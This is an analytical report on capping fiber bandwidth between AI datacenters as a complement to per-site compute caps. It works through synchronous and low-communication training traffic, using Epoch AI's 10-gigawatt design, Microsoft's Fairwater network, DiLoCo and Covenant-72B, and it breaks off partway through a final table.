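# Capping long-haul bandwidth between AI datacenters

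## What a link cap is and why per-site limits may need one

A link cap is a legal limit on how much data can travel per second between sites that hold AI computing hardware. It would accompany a per-site compute cap, which limits how much AI computing power anyone may keep at one location. Fast optical fiber can make two distant datacenters work as one, so two sites that each comply with a per-site cap can jointly do what regulators meant the cap to prevent. A link cap is one possible answer. Several published proposals come near it, but none appears to work out such a limit in full for long-haul links, the fiber routes of tens to thousands of kilometers that join datacenters.

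### Accelerators, training runs and sites

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU). Accelerators differ in speed, so policy writers usually convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, which at its peak performs about 990 trillion arithmetic operations per second. Researchers measure the total computation that goes into a model in FLOP, short for floating-point operations.

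Training sets a language model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers it contains. In each training step, the accelerators run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, and compute a gradient, which is a list with one correction for every parameter. They then apply the corrections. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, is called inference and changes no parameters.

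A large training run would take one accelerator centuries, so developers divide the work among many. Under data parallelism, the method that matters most here, groups of accelerators hold identical copies of the model. Each group processes different text, and the groups then average their gradients so that every copy receives the same corrections. At every step, this averaging moves as much data as the model contains. Developers have therefore preferred to put all of a run's accelerators in one place, on a very fast local network.

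Many proposals for regulating AI through its hardware rely on that preference. They often assume that training the most advanced models takes large, detectable clusters, as Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* According to the online notes to a draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, datacenters above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. Once a site is known, inspectors can count its chips without reading anyone's code. If every training run had to happen at a single site, limiting the size of each site would also limit the size of each run.

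### Two capped sites and one fiber route

Suppose a law caps each site at 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a developer builds two sites at the cap, 100 km apart. If the accelerators average half their peak speed, each site performs about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. While the sites work separately, no model can receive more computation than that in the period.

Now the developer leases fiber between the two sites. Both load the same model, and each trains on its own batch of text. At the end of each step, they exchange gradients and apply the average, so the copies stay identical. After 90 days, this pooled run has put about 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations into one model, though neither site has broken the law. A third site would add another 3.8 × 10²⁶.

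Distance alone does little to stop two sites from training one model together. Light needs about half a millisecond to cover 100 km of fiber, whereas one training step of Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, took roughly six seconds. A low data rate can slow training much more. At two bytes per parameter, that model's gradient fills about 810 gigabytes, which a 100 Gbit/s link would need 65 seconds to carry. If the accelerators sat idle during the transfer, the two sites together would train more slowly than one site alone. A link cap would work by making the accelerators wait for the data in this way.

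Developers have reasons to link sites other than evading a cap, chiefly that it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites next to existing gas power plants, joined by 4,800 km of fiber, and concludes that it is technically feasible. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks datacenters, reported that Google was upgrading the fiber among campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, three of them about 15 miles apart and another about 50 miles away. The firm expected the campuses to form a single gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Microsoft has also linked datacenters in different states for AI training. A link cap would thus restrict something that large companies already do for ordinary commercial reasons.

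### From the accelerator to the far site

A gradient sent between sites first leaves the accelerator's memory and enters the site network, the switches and short cables that connect thousands of machines. Equipment at the edge of the site collects outbound traffic and passes it to a coherent transponder, which converts data into light for long-distance transmission and converts incoming light back into data. The transponder encodes bits in the strength, phase and polarization of the light, which keeps the signal readable over distances that would garble the simpler pulses used inside the building.

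Each transponder sends one data stream on its own wavelength of light. A multiplexer combines dozens of wavelengths onto one fiber strand, and amplifiers every 80 to 100 km restore the fading signal. At the far site, a demultiplexer separates the wavelengths, and transponders pass the data through the site network to the accelerators. Each strand normally carries traffic in one direction, so operators refer to fiber pairs. A common arrangement of 64 wavelengths at 400 Gbit/s each gives one pair 25.6 Tbit/s in each direction.

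A buried cable usually contains many more strands than anyone is using. Strands without transmission equipment at their ends carry nothing and are called dark fiber; once an operator installs the equipment, they become lit fiber. A datacenter owner can lease dark fiber and light it with its own equipment, or buy a wavelength from a telecom carrier that owns and runs the equipment. The lit capacity of a link is the data rate that the installed and activated equipment can carry. Lit capacity is hard for a regulator to monitor because the same pair of strands may carry nothing, 400 Gbit/s or 25.6 Tbit/s, and an operator can change the capacity by working in equipment rooms at the ends and along the route, without digging a new trench that would reveal the change.

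### Limits inside the datacenter

The idea of restricting AI by restricting its communications began with chips a few meters apart. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organization, proposed the Fixed Set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the manufacturer would assemble accelerators into pods. Each chip would be authorized to exchange data at high speed only with others in its pod, and could communicate only very slowly with anything outside. A tamper-resistant component would certify the connections, and chips that detected an unauthorized change would stop working. The same report describes a looser alternative, an adjustable cap, in which each chip would check the cryptographic identity of the chips it talks to and a regulator could raise or lower the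 number it may connect with.

Both versions have a weakness that also affects longer links. Data parallelism needs only the averaged gradients to pass between groups of chips, so a few compromised devices could connect pods whose other chips all obey the rules. O'Gara and colleagues also say regulators may one day need to govern systems of several clusters, possibly in different countries, but they do not specify how.

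Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, moved the limit out of the chip and into the networking equipment around it, which would make it possible to retrofit accelerators already in use. Their aim was to let a country show that its datacenters were serving finished models and not training new ones. Inference passes words in and out of a pod, as short numerical codes called tokens, while data-parallel training passes whole gradients. They estimated both flows for Llama 3.1 405B and a pod of 128 H100s:

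| Traffic in each direction, per pod | Data rate |
|---|---|
| Gradients, exchanged at every step | 131 GB/s (about 1 Tbit/s) |
| Gradients, with 100 times less data exchanged 100 times less often | 13.1 MB/s (about 105 Mbit/s) |
| Tokens for text inference | 85 KB/s (about 0.7 Mbit/s) |
| Illustrative limit | 125 KB/s (1 Mbit/s) |

The middle gradient figure is Scher and Thiergart's rough allowance for low-communication training, in which each group takes many steps alone before the groups combine their changes. The illustrative limit would still make this kind of training about 100 times slower, while allowing text inference. Loading the model into a pod would also take about 75 days, so they suggested a physical switch that opens a fast connection at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours, with cameras and inspections to confirm its position. They considered the approach feasible within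 two years, but warned that the numbers were only a demonstration and that better training methods could force the limit to change.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) prototyped a limit of this kind on a cluster of four GPUs.

### Treaty drafts and the missing long-haul rule

Treaty proposals instead limit computation. *Taking control* (2023) calls for the United States and the United Kingdom to adopt national compute caps, followed by an international treaty under which a multinational body would enforce a global cap. A compute cap limits the computation that may go into an AI system, wherever the hardware is located. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴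 FLOP, and gather chips into monitored facilities.

Only small amounts of hardware can escape that monitoring, since the rules cover every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. This is in effect a very low per-site cap on undeclared hardware, and the rules also account for linked sites. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together, or are connected by more than 25 Gbit/s, according to *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind the draft rules. Fast links can therefore bring hardware under monitoring, but the definition doesn't cap their bandwidth.

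Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found restrictions on bandwidth or latency in five. They classify these as hardware-level controls, which limit what a chip can do rather than how much data the fiber between cities can carry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) comes closer to limiting long-haul links because it focuses on the uplink that connects a datacenter to the outside world, but it aims to record the traffic there, not limit it.

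Scher and Thiergart's estimates show that pod limits do not simply scale up to a whole site. A site with 100,000 accelerators holds about 780 of their pods. If all of them ran text inference at the estimated rate, about 66 MB/s of tokens would flow into the site. Gradient traffic does not grow with the number of accelerators, because two sites in a pooled run exchange one gradient per step. For the same model at the same pace, ordinary training traffic would still be about 2,000 times inference traffic, compared with 1.5 million times for a single pod. But low-communication training, at 13.1 MB/s, would use less bandwidth than inference. These ratios are rough, because compression would shrink the tokens and a larger site would probably train a larger model. Still, a limit on everything that enters and leaves a large site would not have the wide margin between training and inference traffic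 that makes pod limits attractive. A limit on traffic between AI sites alone might be much tighter, since most inference traffic goes to customers.

Rahman, who is also at MIRI, wrote the one direct assessment of capping bandwidth at AI sites. He recommends against it because there are too many broadband customers to audit and because the burden on everyone else would be extreme. But he considers an evader who hides many small groups of accelerators behind household-grade internet connections of about 100 Mbit/s. Large declared sites are few, their locations are known, and their owners must lease or build fiber to join them at high speed, so the auditing objection is much weaker for them. He also objects that low-communication training remains workable at lower data rates if the developer compresses more and synchronizes less often, and this objection still applies to large sites.

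Anyone drafting a link cap would have to decide whether to measure the equipment on a route, the traffic that crosses it or the total leaving a site, since these measures can give very different results. The cap must be low enough that a developer gains little by pooling two sites, yet leave room for the backups, stored data and customer traffic that datacenters exchange every day. It must also stay effective as transponders improve and developers learn to train with less communication, and even if data is routed through a third site. Datacenter owners, the telecom carriers that sell them capacity or the manufacturers of the optical equipment could enforce the cap, and existing law gives governments different powers over each.

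## How much data sites exchange in synchronous training

How long a bandwidth cap keeps accelerators waiting depends on how much data a training run must move between sites and how much time it can spare to do so. For synchronous training, in which all sites combine their gradients at every step, a short formula gives the data rate a link must carry based on these two quantities.

### One training step across several sites

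A training step works the same way across many sites as across two. Each site computes a gradient from its own share of the text, and they all apply the average of these gradients. The developer divides the text in proportion to each site's computing power, so the sites finish at about the same time.

Developers can also give different layers of the model to different accelerators, or split the arithmetic within a single layer. Accelerators that share a model in this way exchange intermediate results many times per step, so developers normally keep that traffic inside one site, and often inside one rack. Data parallelism suits the links between sites because it synchronizes gradients only once per step, according to the definition in *Agora* (2026), a paper on training language models over the internet.

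Synchronous training also makes every accelerator wait for the slowest one. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), the SemiAnalysis report on Google's campuses, points out that a single chip running 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slower. It also reports that all the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok, were trained synchronously. A slow link between sites holds up every accelerator at both ends in the same way.

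### The bandwidth formula

If every site sent its full gradient to every other, each site in a group of 23 would send 22 copies per step. Developers avoid this with all-reduce, one form of which arranges the sites in a ring. With four sites, each cuts its gradient into quarters. In each of three rounds, every site passes one quarter to its neighbor, which adds the matching quarter of its own. Each site then holds one quarter of the finished sum, and three more rounds carry the finished quarters to every site. Each site sends six quarters in total, or 1.5 times the gradient.

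With n sites, each one sends 2(n − 1) pieces, and each piece is 1/n of the gradient. If G is the size of the gradient in bits and t is the time that the run allows for the exchange, then:

data sent by each site per step = 2(n − 1)/n × G

required data rate = 2(n − 1)/n × G ÷ t

The factor 2(n − 1)/n is exactly 1 for two sites and stays below 2 however many sites join. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper, uses the same factor in its simulations. Going from two datacenters to eight raised the data rate that ordinary data-parallel training needed by a factor of about 1.75, as the formula predicts.

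Suppose two sites train a model of one trillion parameters, store each correction in 16 bits, and spend 10 seconds computing each step. The gradient then fills 16 trillion bits (16 Tbit), and each site sends that much to the other at every step. The link must carry 1.6 Tbit/s in each direction if the exchange can overlap the whole step, or 16 Tbit/s if it must fit into one second. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 already has one trillion parameters, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

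Adding sites to this example raises the traffic that leaves each one, but not by much:

| Sites | Each site sends per step | Rate if the exchange takes 10 seconds | Rate if it takes 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 Tbit | 1.6 Tbit/s | 16 Tbit/s |
| 4 | 24 Tbit | 2.4 Tbit/s | 24 Tbit/s |
| 8 | 28 Tbit | 2.8 Tbit/s | 28 Tbit/s |
| 23 | 30.6 Tbit | 3.1 Tbit/s | 30.6 Tbit/s |

The tenfold gap between the last two columns comes entirely from t, which the developer partly controls. In the simplest arrangement, the accelerators stop computing while they exchange gradients, so a one-second exchange stretches each 10-second step to 11 seconds. Developers can avoid some of this delay by overlapping the exchange with computation. Epoch AI notes that a training step produces the gradient for the model's last layer first, so a site can start sending that part while it computes the rest.

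To spread the exchange over the whole step, the sites have to start the next batch while the previous gradients are still in transit, and apply each average about one step late. Late corrections fit the model slightly less well, so 1.6 Tbit/s is best treated as a floor for the example. At 16 Tbit/s, a developer doesn't need such techniques.

Real traffic tends to come in bursts. The network equipment maker Juniper (2025) ran a training job over 50 km links in its laboratory. It expected the long-distance link to carry about 200 Gbit/s on average, but the sites could send up to 800 Gbit/s in each direction while exchanging gradients. A regulator who looked only at the average would see a quarter of the bandwidth the job could use.

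### What sets the length of a step

Adding accelerators shortens each step without changing the amount of data exchanged per step. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token per active parameter, two to process the text and four to compute the gradient. A step therefore lasts as long as the sites take to perform 6 × (active parameters) × (tokens in the batch) operations.

Two sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each, the most the cap allows, together perform about 10²⁰ operations per second at half their peak speed. For a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters on every token, a 10-second step corresponds to a batch of about 165 million tokens. That is large by recent standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, trained on batches of at most 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI. At that batch size, the two sites would finish a step of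 the trillion-parameter model in 3.8 seconds and need at least 4.2 Tbit/s between them.

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many specialized blocks and so need much less computation. MAI-Thinking-1 activates 35 billion of its one trillion parameters per token. Across a large batch, however, every block receives some tokens, so the sites still have to exchange a gradient for all one trillion parameters. With the same hardware and a batch of 165 million tokens, a step would take only about 0.35 seconds, and the exchange would need about 46 Tbit/s even if it fully overlapped with computation. The 1.6 Tbit/s in the example is therefore low for a mixture-of-experts model on very large sites.

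A developer who is short of bandwidth can enlarge the batch, since a batch twice as large takes twice as long to process and so halves the bandwidth needed. But beyond the critical batch size, more text per step adds little progress. Epoch AI uses an estimate that this size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data, so a run with 100 times as much data could use batches only about 10 times as large.

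### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

In 2025 Epoch AI applied this arithmetic to its design for a 10-gigawatt training run. The power would come from 23 gas plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a ring of fiber would connect the sites. Ten gigawatts is enough for about 51,000 server racks with 72 Nvidia GPUs each, or 3.7 million GPUs. Over about 100 days at 30% of peak speed, they would perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which Epoch AI estimated at 100 times the computation used to train Grok 4, the largest run up to then.

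Epoch AI assumed that the developer would spend all of this on a single model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for any token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. It chose this as a stress test, since in practice developers would use much of the hardware to generate synthetic data and run reinforcement learning, which are easier to divide among sites. With a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, the run has about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

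Epoch AI then allowed the sites 250 milliseconds to exchange gradients, about 5% of each step, so that the run would take at most five days longer than at a single location. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 Pbit. The sites pass data both ways around the ring, so each of a site's two links carries slightly less than one full gradient per step. At 6 Pbit/s in each direction, sending the data takes about 190 milliseconds. MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic, has a capacity of 200 Tbit/s, one-thirtieth of that rate.

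Distance adds only about 24 milliseconds to the exchange. Light takes 5 microseconds to cover a kilometer of fiber, and the exchange takes a single trip around the 4,800 km ring. Equipment at each site takes about 28 microseconds to convert light into electrical signals and back, which adds less than a millisecond over 23 sites. Epoch AI expected about one retransmission of corrupted data per exchange, adding about another millisecond. The sites send each piece of the gradient as a continuous stream, so the delay from distance occurs once per exchange, not for every bit. A larger model would take longer to send, but the 24 milliseconds would stay the same.

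Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic about distance. They calculated a round trip of 43.2 milliseconds between the US coasts and judged that standard synchronous training would struggle to overcome it. That would be true if the sites had to trade intermediate results throughout each step, as accelerators that share one model do. If they exchange data only once per 10-second step, the round trip adds 0.4% to the step time.

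Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the datacenters. The server racks would cost about $150 billion more. Burying the cable would cost about $53,000 per kilometer, and 120 fiber pairs and their casing would cost $6,700 per kilometer. Together, these come to $290 million for the whole route. Buying 240 switches for each site would add another $120 million.

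This estimate leaves out the amplifiers and does not list coherent transponders among its components. At 800 Gbit/s per wavelength, a 6 Pbit/s link needs 7,500 wavelengths, so 23 links with equipment at both ends would need about 345,000 transponders. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion and raise the network's cost to a little over 4% of the cost of construction. Even with the transponders included, bandwidth is cheap compared with the computing power it connects, so developers will not limit it to save money.

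The design also includes far more bandwidth than the run strictly needs. If the exchange overlapped the whole 4.8-second step, about 230 Tbit/s per link would be enough, roughly 1/26 of the planned rate. A cap that left a developer with a tenth of the ideal capacity might therefore hurt training much less than that ratio suggests. Epoch AI expected companies to prefer single campuses as long as they could find enough power, because long links add points of failure and permits for interstate construction are complicated. It expected them to turn to many linked sites mainly for clusters beyond 10 gigawatts.

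### Multi-site training in operation

Companies already train models across several buildings or campuses, though most documented runs cover short distances. Google trained the first version of Gemini across multiple datacenters, with one copy of the model on each group of 4,096 TPUs. The groups trained together using synchronous data parallelism, both within and between datacenters. Epoch AI estimates that Google used two to four buildings near one another for Gemini 2.5. Patel and colleagues expected Google to have three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, with a combined gigawatt of power by the end of 2025, alongside its cluster in Iowa and Nebraska. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, although separate clusters can share a campus.

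Meta is doing something similar on a larger scale in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, connected by miles of fiber and working as one machine. Meta used the first phase to train its Muse models and plans to expand the cluster to about one million GPUs. Interruptions occurred once every 47,000 GPU-hours or so on average, which would be roughly every half hour for a job on 100,000 GPUs. Meta still kept more than 85% of the time productive during the initial training of Muse Wonder, its new frontier model. Whether Prometheus counts as one site or several would depend on how a law defines a site.

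Smaller companies can now buy a similar connection. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reported in October that the cloud provider WhiteFiber was selling access to two datacenters 83 km apart as a single cluster, connected by 12 strands of leased dark fiber. StorageReview reported that a field test of the link reached 111.2 Tbit/s with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, and the storage company WEKA (2026), in *Scaling AI Across Sites*, later gave a capacity of 136 Tbit/s. At the lower rate, the 16 Tbit gradient of the two-site example would cross in about 0.14 seconds. Light takes about 0.83 milliseconds to make the round trip through the fiber, which accounts for nearly all of the measured delay. DriveNets, which supplies the network, says that training across the two sites ran at close to single-site speed, even for the most communication-heavy way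 of dividing a model. This is a vendor's benchmark of its own product, but it is consistent with these calculations.

There is less evidence for synchronous training over much longer distances. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters about 1,000 km apart in May 2025. At 16 bits per parameter, each site would have sent about 5.4 Tbit per step. Nvidia describes software for such runs that divides the work based on the different connection speeds within and between clusters. The company also sells Spectrum-XGS networking equipment for single training jobs that span cities or even countries.

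Microsoft has built a long-haul network reserved for AI traffic, called the AI WAN (wide-area network), that joins its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the network, some new and some repurposed. Operators usually count each strand separately, so a mile of cable with 288 strands counts as 288 fiber miles, and the routes total far fewer than 120,000 miles. Microsoft says it had to spread the work across sites because of land and power. Its description of the job matches synchronous data parallelism, in which each GPU processes a slice of the data and shares its results with the others, and all of them update the model at the same time.

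According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (updated July 2026), the Wisconsin site's first building began operating in April and holds about 446,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the illustrative cap of 100,000. Epoch AI expects 889,000 when a second building opens in early 2027 and about 4.5 million in 2028, with 2.3 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The size of the Atlanta site, which opened in October 2025, is harder to estimate. *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips skipped backup* (Rojas, 2026) gives that figure for a hall without backup generators, which matches Microsoft's description of its Atlanta site.

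Microsoft has published less about the capacity of the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta. At its Build conference in 2025, executive vice president Scott Guthrie said that the AI WAN supported up to 400 Tbit/s. Converge Digest reported more than 2 Pbit/s for Microsoft's entire backbone, which also serves its ordinary cloud customers. Neither figure is specific to that link. If all 400 Tbit/s ran between two sites, they could exchange 16-bit gradients for a model of 250 trillion parameters during a 10-second step. That is in line with Microsoft's stated aim of training models with hundreds of trillions of parameters across its Fairwater sites.

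It is less clear whether Microsoft trains any single model this way today. Neither of its two announcements, the second of which is *Infinite scale*, names a model trained across both campuses. The trade publication Data Center Frontier says in *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* that pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns from text, typically stays at one site, while other campuses handle reinforcement learning, synthetic data generation, and evaluation. If so, a bandwidth cap based on gradient traffic would currently restrict what Microsoft plans to do more than what it already does.

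*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) argues that training should stay as close to synchronous as possible, but that this becomes infeasible over a wide-area network, where links are long, slow and uneven. Douillard and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of accelerators spread from the Midwest to the western United States, without reserving extra bandwidth. Ordinary data-parallel steps took more than 10 to 20 times as long as in their comparison run at a single datacenter. They called the comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would arrange the bandwidth in advance. A link cap would remove that option, so the slowdown shows what a cap might do. But when they trained the same model across the same regions with a low-communication method, it ran at about the speed of the single-site version.

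## How little data low-communication training needs

Google's 12-billion-parameter model trained at single-site speed over ordinary links because its groups of accelerators exchanged much less data than synchronous training requires. The method belongs to a family called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). These methods let the sites' copies of the model differ during training, which cuts traffic between sites by a factor of roughly a hundred to a few thousand.

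### Local steps and the outer update

A round of DiLoCo begins with identical copies of the model at every site. Each site then trains alone on its own text for a fixed number of ordinary steps, H. Within a site, accelerators still combine their gradients at every step over the fast local network. After H steps the copies differ, so each site subtracts its new parameters from those it had at the start of the round. The sites average these differences, called outer gradients, use the average to update the model they started from, and begin the next round with the result.

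If θ is the shared model at the start of a round, θₘ is the model at site m after H steps, and M is the number of sites, then:

average difference Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (θ − θₘ)

new shared model = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

OuterOpt is the rule for the outer update. The simplest rule subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the plain average of the sites' models. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as a gradient and applies it with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier updates. In the DiLoCo paper, this produced much better models than plain averaging.

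An outer gradient has one number per parameter no matter how many steps it sums up, so exchanging one every H steps cuts total traffic by a factor of H. The idea comes from federated learning, in which devices such as phones train a shared model without uploading their users' data. The original DiLoCo experiments used models of up to 400 million parameters. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) extended the method to 1.1 billion parameters, using four groups of accelerators on different continents with links of 127 to 935 Mbit/s. Each group trained alone for 500 steps, or about 67 minutes, between exchanges.

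### Streaming the model in fragments

In the original method, the accelerators stop while the sites exchange outer gradients. The link is idle for most of each round and then has to carry the whole model at once, so the method lowers total traffic but not peak traffic. Suppose two sites exchange 4 Tbit every 1,000 seconds. Spread evenly, that requires 4 Gbit/s. If the accelerators wait and the developer accepts a 5% delay, the exchange has to finish in 50 seconds, which requires 80 Gbit/s.

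Streaming DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2025, removes most of this peak. It divides the model into fragments and schedules each one separately, so the sites exchange a small part of the model at a time. They keep training during the transfer and apply each averaged fragment a few steps late. The researchers reported little loss of quality for delays of up to five steps. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) extends the overlap between training and transfer to a whole round of local steps and avoids late updates, but its tests covered only models of at most 0.5 billion parameters on up to 16 groups.

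Developers can also send each number in fewer bits. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, cutting the outer gradients from 16 bits to 4 raised a 2-billion-parameter model's prediction error by a negligible 0.09%. At 2 bits the error rose by 32%, and at 1 bit by 83%. Simple rounding therefore stops working somewhere below 4 bits, but more elaborate compression can go much lower.

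### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

Earlier versions of DiLoCo made every site wait for the slowest one at each exchange. In Google's newer design, each group of accelerators, called a learner, trains continuously and sends fragments of the model to a central synchronizer that runs on ordinary processors. The synchronizer waits briefly to collect a fragment from as many learners as it can, averages what has arrived, and sends the updated fragment back. A learner that has crashed or fallen behind misses that update without stopping the others. Google divided the model into 24 fragments and set H to 24, so each learner sends and receives one fragment per step. It also made the fragments similar in size to keep the traffic even.

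Google simulated how much bandwidth a 5-billion-parameter model would need if the accelerators were to spend 95% of their time computing:

| Datacenters and step time | Data-parallel training | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 datacenters, 1 second | 113 Gbit/s | 1.9 Gbit/s | 0.49 Gbit/s |
| 8 datacenters, 1 second | 198 Gbit/s | 3.3 Gbit/s | 0.84 Gbit/s |
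| 2 datacenters, 5 seconds | 23 Gbit/s | 0.39 Gbit/s | 0.10 Gbit/s |
| 8 datacenters, 5 seconds | 40 Gbit/s | 0.68 Gbit/s | 0.17 Gbit/s |

With eight datacenters and one-second steps, the bandwidth falls from 198 to 0.84 Gbit/s, a factor of about 240. The ring formula for synchronous training suggests a smaller saving. If both methods fully overlap their exchanges with computation, the data-parallel run needs 140 Gbit/s and the 4-bit version about 1.5 Gbit/s, a factor of 96 (24 local steps times four from compression). Part of the reported 240-fold saving probably comes from how much overlap the simulation allows each method, so a hundredfold saving is the safer estimate.

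In the simulation, performance also falls slowly as bandwidth shrinks. With 0.26 Gbit/s instead of 0.84, the accelerators in the eight-datacenter case would still compute half the time.

The 12-billion-parameter run tested the design on real links, using 2 to 5 Gbit/s of long-distance bandwidth across four US regions, according to Google's summary of the work, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). At 16 bits per parameter, a full gradient fills 192 Gbit and would take 38 to 96 seconds to cross such a link. One of 24 equal fragments would take 1.6 to 4 seconds, and in the run each exchange fitted within a single training step. Douillard notes that existing internet connections between datacenters can supply this bandwidth, so a developer would not need to build a dedicated network.

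Google developed the method mainly to limit the damage from chip failures, rather than to save bandwidth. In a conventional run, one failed chip can interrupt all the others, and failures become more frequent as clusters grow. Google simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average. Conventional training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure and add chips back later did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for 16 separate learners. Developers of very large models may therefore adopt low-communication training even where bandwidth is plentiful. If they do, the method will already be mature when a link cap takes effect.

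### Covenant-72B and what has followed

Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, is the largest finished model from this kind of training with detailed published measurements. Volunteers and paid contributors trained it over the public internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with suitable hardware could take part (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each participant supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Up to 20 participants contributed to any one round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. Software on a blockchain scored their updates and selected which to include.

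The participants took 30 local steps per round and compressed their updates much more than Google did. They split the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This comes to about 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than a 32-bit gradient. Each participant kept the changes it had not sent and added most of them to its next update. This technique, called error feedback, helps explain why 2-bit values worked in this run, although Google found that rounding everything to 2 bits ruined the model.

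Each round had 20 minutes of computing followed by an average pause of 70 seconds, so the GPUs were busy about 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report this figure for links of at most 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down. The short pause is hard to reconcile with those speeds, because each update is about 16 Gbit. Uploading one at 110 Mbit/s takes more than two minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other participants at 500 Mbit/s would take about ten. The pause could be that short only if much of the transfer overlapped with computing or the links were faster.

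The volume of data is a more reliable guide than the pause. Over a round of about 21 minutes, each participant sent an average of 12 Mbit/s and received about 240 Mbit/s. Participants receive more than they send because each one downloads every other participant's update separately, so incoming traffic grows with the number of participants. With only two sites using the same compression, each would receive one update per round.

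Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary datacenter on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%. The models differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of low-communication training. Llama 2 is also an old model. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might look old-fashioned in 2026.

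Other developers have aimed for larger models. *DiLoCoX* (2025) had already reported pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gbit/s network, 357 times as fast as ordinary synchronous training would run there. 0G, the company behind DiLoCoX, describes it as a general training framework and Covenant-72B as a working model that anyone can download. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announced distributed pre-training at the hundred-billion-parameter scale. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* described a plan, not a completed run, to train a trillion-parameter model on the network that had trained Covenant-72B.

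Macrocosmos points out that every participant in data-parallel training must hold the whole model, so the smallest participant's memory limits the model's size. *Agora* describes a 40-day run that avoided this limit by having each machine hold only a few layers. Its 330 contributors, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model. The machines exchanged intermediate results, compressed about a hundredfold, over the internet and reached 63% of the efficiency of a centralized cluster.

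Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, 2026) combined this idea with the compression later used for Covenant-72B. Shrinking the intermediate results by 87.5% raised the prediction error of a 512-million-parameter model by about 4%. These methods matter most for small, scattered groups of GPUs. A site near a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents has plenty of memory for a trillion-parameter model, so it can use the simpler data-parallel form of DiLoCo.

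### Two sites and a trillion parameters

In the example of two sites training a trillion-parameter model with 10-second steps, synchronous training needs at least 1.6 Tbit/s in each direction. With low-communication training, the average rate is the size of the compressed update divided by the time between exchanges:

| Method | Bits per parameter | Time between exchanges | Average rate in each direction |
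|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 16 | 10 seconds | 1.6 Tbit/s |
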